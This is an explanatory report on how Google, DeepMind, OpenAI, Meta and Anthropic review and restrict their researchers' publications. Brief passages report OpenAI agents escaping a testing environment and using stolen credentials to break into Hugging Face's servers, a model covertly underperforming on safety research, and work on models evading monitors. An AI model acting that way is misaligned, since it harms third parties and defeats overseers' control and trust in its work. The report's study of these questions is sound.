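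The authors asked for clearance around November 1, 2021. Jay Yagnik, a vice president, set up a special "resolution committee" to consider the request, which sounds like the appeal that Gebru never had. According to Chatterjee, though, the committee's chairman reported up to Dean, as did Yagnik himself, and Yagnik refused to appoint an independent group. On March 23, 2022, after nearly five months, the committee refused clearance. Chatterjee said he would take the matter to Pichai and the board of Alphabet, and Google fired him that month. (His complaint dates the firing to May 23, but he had already sued on May 6.)

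Google said the rebuttal did not meet its standards and would not say why it had fired Chatterjee, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google Faces Internal Battle Over Research on AI to Speed Chip Design*. In his complaint, Chatterjee says Google has since admitted in court filings that it fired him for making baseless accusations of fraud. Even if Google had a good reason to discipline a manager for how he spoke about colleagues, it could still have been wrong to stop the paper.

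The complaint also alleges that the original paper never went through PubApprove before Google submitted it to *Nature*. If so, Google put the rebuttal through a special committee after letting the original skip even the normal check. Chatterjee's evidence for this is uncertain. In a June 2021 email to Pichai, he wrote only that there was "reason to believe" it. His account of the authorship is better supported. Android Police, summarising a *New York Times* report, also writes that two people who shared his doubts were listed as authors on the preprint but not on the *Nature* version.

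After someone leaked the rebuttal in 2022, outside scientists could examine the dispute. Google had released part of its code that January, according to Communications of the ACM. Andrew Kahng and Chung-Kuan Cheng at the University of California, San Diego, spent about a year trying to reproduce the method from that code, in contact with Google. The chip-design researcher Patrick Madden told Communications of the ACM that RePlAce had an advantage of 30 to 35% in their results, which he considered consistent with the leaked draft. Kahng had previously reviewed the paper for *Nature* and written a commentary welcoming the authors' promise to share their code.

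Google DeepMind answered its critics in a paper, objecting mainly that the San Diego group had given the system no practice on earlier designs and too little computing power. The objection about practice is reasonable, but it does not refute the leaked draft, which tested the system with 48 hours of practice. Data Center Dynamics notes that Google has used the system, now called AlphaChip, on several generations of its own chips. This shows that the method is useful at Google, but not that it beats the alternatives. According to *AlphaChip (controversy)*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, commentators were still pointing out four years after the *Nature* paper that no peer-reviewed study had reproduced its disputed results.

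The exchange has not settled which method is best, but it makes Google's stated reason for refusing clearance look weak. Specialists thought the rebuttal's question was worth a year's work, and they reached a similar answer. If Google had cleared the paper, peer reviewers could have judged its quality, and the *Nature* authors could have replied to it in 2022.

In July 2023 Judge Frederick Chung tentatively rejected Google's request to throw out Chatterjee's lawsuit for wrongful termination and retaliation (The Star, *Fired Google AI engineer's whistleblower lawsuit moves ahead*, 2023). Chung held that Chatterjee had adequately supported his claim that Google fired him for refusing to take part in something illegal. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a case. Neither side appears to have announced a verdict or settlement since.

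Even if Chatterjee wins, researchers would not gain a right to publish. In a footnote to his complaint, he says he does not count Google's refusal to publish the rebuttal among the wrongs it did him as an employee. The court may decide whether Google punished him for reporting what he believed was fraud, but he has not asked it to decide whether Google could keep his paper private.

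## Why did Google and DeepMind delay papers after ChatGPT?

Google's reviewers in 2020 worried mainly about papers that could make the company look bad. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google also began to hold back papers that made it look good, because competitors could use the research.

In February 2023 Dean told his staff to hold off sharing their work outside Google, according to a May 2023 *Washington Post* report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. He had run his department like a university for years, and it had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. Under the new policy, researchers could release a paper only after Google had had a chance to use its findings in products, according to a summary of the same report in Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*.

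Dean's reason was that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. The obvious example was the Transformer, the Google design that OpenAI used to build ChatGPT. But Google published it in June 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT came out, so delaying the paper by a few months would hardly have mattered. Google had been slow to turn its own idea into a popular chatbot, and it seems to have recognised this, since Fox Business reports that it also sped up product launches in 2023.

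Dean's rule had no end date, which made it harsher in one respect than a fixed delay. A faster way to train a model can go into a product within months, but a study of how chatbots flatter their users has no obvious product to wait for, so under a literal reading of the rule it might never be published. It is unclear how literally Google applied the rule, because the public account comes from people who knew what Dean had said at one staff meeting.

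Two months later, Google merged Dean's Brain team with DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014, and put DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis in charge. Pichai said the combined team would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (Alba and Love, 2023). The merger put Brain's researchers under DeepMind's management. Carlini had joined Brain in 2018 because he thought it was by far the best place to do research in the open. He named the merger as the most important change behind his decision to leave.

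### The embargo of 2025

On April 1, 2025, the *Financial Times* described DeepMind's publication rules, based on interviews with seven current and former research scientists. DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Researchers also needed several approvals before they could publish, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

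DeepMind does not appear to have published a definition of "strategic", so reviewers decide what counts. They could include a new way to train Gemini, for example, and exclude a study of how people use chatbots. The scientists' accounts suggest that the term mainly covered innovations useful to competitors and results unflattering to Gemini.

Holding back a new training method for six months gives Google a head start, which is the advantage Dean wanted in 2023. Holding back a poor test result for Gemini needs a different justification, because rivals can test Gemini themselves. The delay gives Google no technical lead and only keeps the bad news from being published under its name.

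A six-month delay can also make a comparison of Gemini with its rivals worthless. Google launched Gemini 2.5 in late March 2025 and had replaced it with Gemini 3 by late that year. A comparison using Gemini 2.5 that was finished in May and held for six months would have come out in November, when few readers still cared about the older model. Training methods usually stay useful for longer.

### DeepMind's reply

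DeepMind acknowledged that it had changed its policy. It said it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its rules to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). It also presented the changes as a benefit to authors, who would learn early whether they could publish (Berkowitz, *Shifting Tides*). A person close to DeepMind told the *Financial Times* that some researchers had been frustrated at working on papers that the company would later refuse for strategic or competitive reasons.

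The same person said DeepMind still published hundreds of papers a year and did not block papers about security flaws. It released those under a "responsible disclosure" policy, which requires researchers to tell the affected company about a flaw and give it a chance to fix it before they publish.

Knowing early whether work can be published can save a researcher from wasting a year, but an early decision can also stop a study before anyone writes it up, as with Google's sensitive topics review. The number of papers DeepMind publishes is a weaker defence, because the scientists had complained about which papers it withheld. It could publish hundreds every year while keeping back the few that rivals most wanted to read.

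### Which papers were delayed, and which were refused?

An embargo only delays a paper, so its authors eventually get credit for it, which they don't if the company refuses to publish. Press coverage of the *Financial Times* report often used phrases such as "holding back" for both.

| What researchers described | Delay or refusal? | Response from DeepMind's side |
|---|---|---|
| "Strategic" papers on generative AI | Delay of up to six months | Acknowledged a change of policy |
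| Papers with sensitive information about Gemini | Refusal | No specific answer |
| Results in which Gemini did worse than rivals | Refusal | No specific answer |
| Research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models | Refusal, to avoid seeming hostile | Denied blocking papers on security flaws |
| Carlini's security papers | Neither in the end: he forced them through | No public answer |

The evidence that DeepMind blocked papers outright is weaker than the evidence for the embargo. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says DeepMind blocked some papers entirely, including unflattering comparisons with competitors. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says only that such work was "held back", which could mean delayed or blocked. None of this coverage gives a title or an author for a blocked paper, so outsiders can't check whether reviewers also had a scientific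 objection.

The two sides directly contradict each other only in the dispute over OpenAI's weaknesses, and even there both could be partly right. DeepMind may normally publish such papers once the other company has had time to fix the flaw, but have stopped this one because it looked like an attack on a competitor. The refusal also spared OpenAI some embarrassment, which suggests that reviewers were not simply protecting Gemini. If the account is accurate, DeepMind withheld information from people who used OpenAI's models in order to avoid a public quarrel.

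### Careers and departures

The restrictions were a direct reason for some researchers to leave. One of the *Financial Times*'s sources said, in ITdaily's version of the quotation, "If you're not allowed to publish, that's a career killer for a researcher." Another former DeepMind scientist complained that the company now cared more about the product and less about research for the public good.

Even a temporary embargo can do lasting damage to a career. Suppose a DeepMind team finishes a paper in January and a university group posts the same idea in April. When the embargo ends in July, the DeepMind team appears to have followed the university group, and it may have no public evidence that it had the idea first.

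Researchers can also miss the chance to publish because they can't get enough computing time for an experiment, and so have no paper to submit for review. ITdaily reports that teams working on commercial Gemini products had better access to resources than research teams.

Carlini objected more out of concern for security than for his own career. He argued that "no one organization will be able to figure everything out by themselves", in a passage of his resignation essay quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. On that view, an embargo on security research also slows outsiders who might find a defence.

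Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff through public information, has tried to measure DeepMind's losses. Nolan reports that DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. DeepMind made 49% of such hires across Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6% by 2025–26. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, pointed out that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and the firm's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions.

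The timing of the departures is weak evidence that publishing delays caused them, because so much else changed in those years. The five current and former employees who spoke to Nolan blamed the recent exits on rivals' pay offers, shares in companies about to go public, sinking morale and Google's position in the AI race. Where people went is also evidence against publishing as their main motive. Of those who left in the past year, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Anthropic hired the most, and Carlini says it keeps its work on training models private, so anyone who cared most about publishing that kind of work would have done better at a university.

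According to Zeki, specialists in the subjects the embargo covers, language models and systems that also handle images or sound, made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind but only 15.6% of those who joined. Zeki calls this a net loss, but if DeepMind was hiring at least two people for every one who left, it still gained specialists in these subjects overall. The embargo may have led some of them to leave, but rivals also pay the most for these specialists, which could explain their higher share among leavers.

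### Did any papers pass easily?

DeepMind staff do not appear to have publicly described a paper that passed the new review without trouble. This is weak evidence that such papers are rare, because people seldom give interviews about reviews that go smoothly.

Safety research could pass Google DeepMind's review, so a general ban on discussing AI's dangers seems unlikely. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, a catalogue of the laboratory's safety work, lists *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, which concerns whether advanced models could evade oversight and understand their own circumstances. It also lists *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*.

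A list of published papers doesn't show how long each one was delayed or what had to be cut, and it leaves out papers DeepMind refused to publish. Safety papers may also be easier to clear than papers about training Gemini, because rivals gain less from them. That would fit the accounts the *Financial Times* collected, in which reviewers were most worried about competitors and comparisons.

### The reorganisation of 2026

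On August 5, 2026, Google announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) that Hassabis would give up day-to-day control of DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, now runs operations from California and reports directly to Pichai. Dean, whose 2023 rule had begun the tightening, left the same day to start a company with three colleagues.

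The *Financial Times* reported in July that DeepMind had already moved most of the original AlphaFold authors to other work during the previous year. Some went to Gemini projects and others to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or Alphabet's drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, according to Nolan. Those on Gemini projects are likely to publish less if the embargo still applies to them. DeepMind could go on publishing much as before in enzyme design and genomics, which are established sciences. By Zeki's count, 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors have left DeepMind.

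Google co-founder Sergey Brin gained influence over the same period. He has no executive title but has become one of the strongest voices in Google's AI strategy, and Kavukcuoglu works at the desk next to his. This comes from the *Financial Times*'s August reporting, as summarised in Chinese by 鲍 in *诺贝尔奖得主让位，联合创始人布林复出*. The same report describes friction over Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away, which brought Google little commercial return. A person close to Google disputed that there were tensions and pointed out that Hassabis had led the first release of Gemini.

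The friction over AlphaFold matters for publishing because the system is DeepMind's best example of the benefits of openness. Sherwood News reports that more than two million researchers in 190 countries have used AlphaFold2. When the embargo became public in 2025, Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, head of the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing projects as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. Her example seemed far-fetched at the time because the reported embargo covered generative AI, not biology. It is more plausible if senior people at Google now consider the free release of AlphaFold a mistake.

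Google denies that DeepMind has lost its independence. A spokesperson said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). In September, Google and DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, a forum for their own and outside researchers that aims to make complex academic research accessible to the public (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*). Google's staff presumably still need clearance for what they contribute.

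The embargo has probably survived the reorganisation, but the evidence is indirect. In late August 2026, Nolan again described the six-month wait and the tougher review and mentioned no change to either, though she was citing the *Financial Times* report from the year before. Google does not appear to have announced an end to the embargo by December 2026.

### The protest over criticism

In November 2026, DeepMind staff in London protested against a different restriction, a contract clause that bars some of them for life from criticising Google. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), the dispute grew after Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had left in October over Google's military work, defied the clause in a BBC interview. Dozens of employees then joined an internal discussion of it.

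Google answered that it does not enforce the ban against former employees and has removed the post-employment part from new contracts. But Google has not changed existing contracts. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes a spokesperson saying the company had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes one employee who concluded that if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose "is to basically intimidate people".

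The clause may affect what the public learns about refusals, though it does not decide whether a paper gets clearance. A former researcher who accuses DeepMind of suppressing a paper is criticising Google, so anyone with the old contract has a reason to make that accusation anonymously or not at all.

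## Who decides what OpenAI researchers may publish?

In 2018, OpenAI wrote that it was publishing most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. Both expectations appear in its Charter, a statement of principles that OpenAI still links from its website.

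OpenAI gave only safety and security as reasons for publishing less. It did not mention competitors or its own reputation, or say who would decide which papers to withhold. It does not appear to have published its review rules since then, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from people who left. Those people mainly worked on safety, policy or economics, which is close to the research OpenAI had expected to share more of.

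### From open papers to selective release

When OpenAI was founded in December 2015, it encouraged its researchers to publish their papers and code. The first well-known exception was GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. In *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI linked to the research paper but held back the full model because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released a much smaller version first and larger ones in stages, ending with the full model that November.

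OpenAI restricted the GPT-2 model but still published the research. By 2023 it was restricting research too. The GPT-4 technical report left out basic facts about how OpenAI had built the model. The company cited both safety and competition, although its Charter had not listed competition as a reason to publish less.

### Miles Brundage's departure

The most informative public account of OpenAI's review comes from Miles Brundage, who helped write its rules. He worked at OpenAI for more than six years, first leading policy research and then advising executives on readiness for artificial general intelligence. He left in October 2024, partly to have more freedom to publish. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its staff's work "from so many different angles", that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he thought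 important.

Brundage considered some limits on publishing reasonable for a company and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policies, though he had not always agreed with its position. But he wrote that, for him, "the constraints have become too much".

Brundage's account shows that OpenAI had rules in writing by 2024 and had revised them more than once. It also suggests that several people with different concerns read the same paper. He did not identify the reviewers, explain whether one could overrule another, or name a paper they had stopped. He mentioned an unfinished paper on how to describe levels of AI progress, which he hoped he and OpenAI could publish soon.

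Brundage's subject probably made review harder. He wanted to study how governments should regulate companies like OpenAI, and a company's policy staff have an obvious interest in what its researchers recommend to regulators. A paper on a new training method could help a rival, but it is unlikely to be used to support a law the company opposes.

Publishing limits were only one of his reasons for leaving. His advisory job left him too little time for research, and he wanted to be, and be seen as, more impartial. He wrote that people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. Even without any review, many readers would have discounted an OpenAI employee's paper on AI regulation. He expected to lose access to some information about the newest systems, but thought enough was public for him to make his arguments from outside the company.

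He could not say which reason mattered most. Fortune (2024) described his exit as one of a string of resignations, including those of Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder. The timing is not evidence that they also left over publishing.

Brundage's departure changed who oversaw research on AI's economic effects. The Economic Research team, led by Pamela Mishkin, had until recently been part of his group. OpenAI moved it under Ronnie Chatterji, its new chief economist.

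### The dispute over economic research

By late 2025, some people who knew that team's work thought OpenAI was avoiding bad news. WIRED reported in December that the company had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's potential harm to the economy, citing four people familiar with the matter. Job losses were one example, according to eWeek's summary of the report, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Tom Cunningham, an economist on the team, had left in September. In a parting message to colleagues, he described a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for OpenAI.

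Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal memo. He argued that because OpenAI was putting the technology into the world, it should build solutions to the problems as well as study them, but he did not tell staff to avoid hard subjects.

The memo's effect depends on whether reviewers treated its principle as a hope or as a condition for publication. An economist can measure how many junior accountants lose work to chatbots without knowing how to help them. If such a paper had to wait until OpenAI could announce a retraining programme alongside it, Kwon's principle would work much like Dean's 2023 rule at Google, under which papers had to wait for products. No public evidence shows that OpenAI applied the principle that way.

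OpenAI told WIRED that it had widened the scope of the team's work since hiring its chief economist. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the team studied where AI was bringing benefits and also "where societal impacts or disruptions may arise". That doesn't fully answer the complaint, because a team can study more subjects and still have trouble releasing its bleaker results.

Little is on record about who could approve or stop a study. Brundage's post confirms that Chatterji took over the team, and the head of a team presumably has a say in what it releases. Kwon, the executive in charge of strategy, told economists in a memo what sort of work the company expected. Neither document shows that Chatterji or Kwon blocked a paper.

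The claim that OpenAI held back unwelcome findings rests on WIRED's anonymous sources and Cunningham's message. No public account appears to name a study that OpenAI refused to clear, or the person who made that decision. Reuters compared drafts of Google papers with the final versions, but nobody has publicly done the same for OpenAI's economics papers.

Four people gave similar accounts, which is decent evidence that OpenAI had become more cautious but weaker evidence of why. Forecasts of job losses are very uncertain, so a reviewer might have sincerely found a study unconvincing, or might have used the uncertainty as an excuse to block it.

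OpenAI has since announced several programmes for outside economists. Three professors work there part-time as Economists in Residence and lead their own projects, and three doctoral students are visiting researchers. The Economic Research Exchange supports researchers who stay at their own institutions. Its first group has 19 members, from universities including Chicago, Columbia and Berkeley.

These programmes could make it harder to suppress a result, since a tenured professor risks much less than an employee by complaining about a blocked paper. But OpenAI chooses the participants, and its own economists support the Exchange's projects. The company describes the Exchange as "independent inquiry", though its list of participants doesn't show who makes the final decision on publishing.

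### The dismissals of October 2026

Disclosure rules also cover what employees tell outsiders in conversation, and employees can lose their jobs for breaking them. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information.

Two of them, Korbak and Balesni, had worked on an investigation into a serious security failure. In July OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and METR published a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

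The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings on October 1. OpenAI said then that the three had mishandled information "outside established company procedures", as Forlini (2026) recounts in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. On October 9, the company said an investigation had found that they broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not specify the violations or link them to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

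Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He wrote that talking to METR was his job.

The day before OpenAI's second statement, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that the investigation was unprecedented and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". They said Korbak had made every effort to follow the policies in place at the time and OpenAI's long-standing norms for working with outsiders.

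Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, which includes being able to check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason in her case was her access to an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked its IT staff to remove it.

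Balesni's account describes an informal disclosure check. He cut the sensitive material himself and his managers knew about the work, but the letter does not mention a separate reviewer who approved the edited documents. An informal check like this is quick and works as long as everyone trusts the author. But if a dispute arises later, the author may have no formal clearance to show.

OpenAI's description of "clear policies" and the researchers' description of policies "in real time" could both be accurate. A company can have a clear general rule against sharing confidential information but no specific rule about what an invited investigator may see. METR could hardly have investigated the break-in without some confidential information, so someone had to decide what Korbak could pass on. Neither side appears to have said publicly who made that decision.

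OpenAI had earlier described its confidentiality and publication terms for outside testers, which cover what testers may reveal. It does not appear to have published its rules on what employees may reveal to testers. Without those rules or a list of the alleged violations, outsiders can't judge whether the three researchers broke the rules. The researchers naturally present their conduct as normal, while OpenAI may have evidence it can't release without exposing the information it was trying to protect.

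OpenAI's lack of detail also makes it hard for the remaining staff to learn from the case. The three wrote that if conduct that seemed normal a month earlier can lead to dismissal, their former colleagues are "left guessing where the line is". Employees who are unsure of a rule will probably share less than it allows, and some may decide that a study involving outsiders isn't worth the risk.

The three asked OpenAI to "set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organizations". They also urged it to keep chief executive Sam Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. They did not propose detailed rules. A workable procedure would at least name who can approve sharing a document and give the employee that approval in writing.

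The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. OpenAI had not done so by November, when its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four groups. The assessment protocols also cover discussions with employees.

### The mathematics manuscripts

OpenAI still publishes a great deal of research. Between October 26 and November 6, 2026, it posted at least six items on its research page, including a test of how well AI agents handle laboratory work and an account of how the company detects misbehaviour by its models. Its largest release, on October 6, contained 722 mathematics manuscripts.

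The results came from an unreleased model that OpenAI began training on August 28. By September 21 it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the pace surprised the company's mathematicians and led to internal discussions about how to tell the field.

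OpenAI took more care with an earlier, smaller batch of papers, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, than with its October release. People prepared the earlier manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then converted each argument into a form that a computer could check. Nearly every paper in the October release came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI listed one paper as an exception to its standard procedure because a person had edited it for readability.

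OpenAI sought outside advice before releasing them. It approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board, but they set up an independent group instead, with the company's agreement. The nine members of the group, AGMAI, include the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. They accept no payment for the work and have no power over any company's decisions.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that on September 29 the group asked AI companies to stop testing hard mathematics problems on private models, and to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. The group warned of a "two-tier system" in which the companies got ahead of everyone else. OpenAI took some of this advice. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it announced that it was publishing ten summaries of the model's reasoning, statistics on attempted problems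 and estimates of computing use, which averaged about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking per result. But it declined the group's main request, saying it was important to keep testing its internal models on mathematics.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that two others relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Three out of 722 is about 0.4%, but one day is too short to show how many errors readers will eventually find. OpenAI had warned that some results without computer-checked proofs might have problems, and had promised to correct errors quickly and keep every earlier version public.

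OpenAI changed its process again for three results in mathematics, computer science and physics that it announced on October 26. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data". The company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organise groups to understand the results, and they recommended three different release strategies.

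Outside experts therefore had some influence over how OpenAI released its mathematics. That doesn't help an employee whose paper the company would prefer not to publish. Papers like these should pass a competitive review easily, because a proof in pure mathematics is of little use to rivals training a model and is good publicity for the model that found it.

Unflattering results are a better test of what OpenAI will let its researchers publish. In November 2026 the company reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. OpenAI's engineers can try to fix a fault in a model, which fits Kwon's wish for solutions as well as problems. An economist who finds that the company's products are putting people out of work may have no fix to offer.

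## How do Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft, Apple and DeepSeek differ?

Leaks, lawsuits and resignation letters have revealed a good deal about how Google reviews papers and something about how OpenAI does, but the public knows much less about other large AI developers. None of the five companies here appears to have published a full account of who reads a manuscript before release, so the evidence consists of general policy statements, a few press reports and the papers themselves.

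The five companies started with different publication policies. For years, Meta and Microsoft gave their researchers wide freedom to publish, while Apple did not let its researchers publish until 2016. Anthropic decided early to publish some kinds of research and keep others private. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, gives its models away and describes in detail how it built them.

### Meta

Meta's long-term research lab, FAIR (Fundamental Artificial Intelligence Research), worked much like a university department. Turing Award winner Yann LeCun co-founded it in 2013. Its researchers developed PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks, and the Llama family of language models, according to heise online's *FAIR*. Meta made these freely available, at least in part, though it did not disclose Llama's training data.

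In autumn 2025 Meta added another review for FAIR's papers before publication. The Information first reported the change in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir in Its AI Group*. Two people described the new review, and six said that some of FAIR's staff saw it as restricting a freedom they had previously had. Meta had spent much of the year pushing FAIR to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research, which can help competitors. The new review seems meant to protect Meta's competitive position, but the sources did not say who the extra reviewers were or what they looked for.

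A Meta spokesperson replied, "we have not prevented researchers from publishing". The researchers had complained about an extra step, not a ban, so the reply doesn't contradict the report. An extra step can still delay a paper or discourage researchers from publishing it. But nobody has publicly named a paper that Meta delayed or refused, or described a fixed waiting period like DeepMind's six-month embargo, so the evidence of suppression is weaker for Meta than for Google.

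LeCun was upset enough to tell colleagues in September that perhaps he should quit as FAIR's chief scientist, according to two of The Information's sources. On November 19 he told staff he would leave at the end of the year to start a company, according to a memo cited in Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). Meta planned to partner with the new company.

The publication rule was probably one of several grievances LeCun had. In July, Meta had made Shengjia Zhao, a researcher it had hired from OpenAI, chief scientist of its new Superintelligence Labs. LeCun kept his title at FAIR but would report to Alexandr Wang, a newcomer who led the labs, according to Fortune (2025). According to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*, LeCun considered stepping down partly because of Zhao's appointment. He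 also openly doubted that large language models, on which Meta was spending heavily, were the right approach to AI. His start-up was to develop "world models", which learn how their surroundings behave from video and spatial data as well as text.

FAIR had been losing people and influence before the extra review. In April 2025, Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president for AI research and the public face of its open approach, announced that she was leaving after eight years (Fortune, 2025). More than half of the researchers who wrote the original Llama paper had left within months of its publication. Former employees said FAIR had been "dying a slow death" as Meta favoured commercial teams, and in October the company cut about 600 jobs from its AI division (Fortune, 2025). These losses would reduce the number of papers FAIR published even if reviewers approved every manuscript.

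Meta appointed Dawn Song as its new vice president of AI research in June 2026. Song is a computer security professor at Berkeley and reports to Nat Friedman, a head of Superintelligence Labs, according to Wallstreetcn's *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta*. Song sees AI agents that provide "economic value" as the next frontier (Chow, 2026, *Meta’s new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone*). That view fits the push towards products, but Song built a career on published research and may also want to protect the freedom to publish.

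Meta has been more open in other ways in 2026. In August it released new open-weight models, according to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026). Anyone who downloads the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, can run the model. But the weights don't show how the company trained it, so a company can release them and still withhold the paper that would help a rival most.

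In October, Meta announced six mathematics papers in *Solving Open Research Problems Together* (2026), which mathematicians had worked on over several months with Muse Spark, Meta's language model. Like OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts, these papers were an easy case for reviewers. A paper on a new training method used in Meta's own products would be a better test of FAIR's freedom to publish. Meta does not seem to have said whether the extra review still applies.

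### Anthropic

Anthropic is the only one of the five that has publicly named a whole category of research it keeps back. In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), it divides its work into three types:

- Capabilities research makes AI systems better at tasks in general, for example by making language models more efficient. Anthropic generally does not publish it.
- "Alignment capabilities" research develops ways to train systems to be more helpful, honest and harmless.
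- "Alignment science" tests whether those methods work and whether models are really as safe as they seem.

Anthropic gave safety as its reason, saying "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It applied the same caution to products. It trained the first version of Claude, its main model, in spring 2022 but at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it to the public. It began releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed.

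In 2019, several of Anthropic's future founders worked out the influential "scaling laws", which predict how much a model improves as its size and training data increase. The team went on to lead the training of OpenAI's GPT-3. Under the 2023 rule, Anthropic would probably keep a discovery like the scaling laws private.

The categories are hard to separate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers they prefer. Anthropic counts this as safety research, but acknowledges that others in the field disagree because the method also makes models more commercially valuable. A paper on a way to make Claude both more honest and much cheaper to train would fall into two categories with opposite rules, and the statement doesn't identify who would decide which rule applies.

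Anthropic's rule also protects its business, which depends on selling access to Claude. A company worried only about competitors would withhold mostly the same papers as one worried only about the speed of AI progress. They would disagree about a training method that rivals already use, because publishing it would hardly speed up progress but might reveal how Anthropic built Claude.

Anthropic's staff have described the company's intentions more than its procedures. Deep Ganguli, who runs the nine-person societal impacts team, told The Verge that he looks for "inconvenient truths" that AI companies have incentives not to publicise, and wants to share them with the public and Anthropic's leaders. beSpacific's *It’s their job to keep AI from destroying everything* excerpts the interview. Ganguli's promise to "tell the truth" is encouraging, but he made it while working at Anthropic and did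 not describe how a disputed paper gets approved.

Anthropic writes on its *Societal Impacts* team page, "We publish what we learn". In March 2026 the team published interviews with nearly 81,000 users about their hopes and fears for AI. That is unusually large for a qualitative study, though such a survey is easier for a company to publish than evidence that its chatbot harms people. Anthropic has also released data for outside researchers, who may report things its own staff would not.

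Anthropic's publications are broadly consistent with its 2023 rule. In December 2026 its *Research* page listed 50 posts by its alignment team, 39 by the team that stress-tests its models and 35 on how models work internally. The page listed no team for training more capable models. The closest was the engineering team, which builds the infrastructure that runs Claude and had 30 posts.

Anthropic's main change in 2026 was to give its research on society a larger platform. In March it launched the Anthropic Institute, which is meant to combine work from several teams and, in the words of Anthropic's announcement, "broadcast our work to the world". One of its recruits was Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI. Anthropic says the Institute will have information "that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess", according to eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Institute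 to Examine AI’s Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*.

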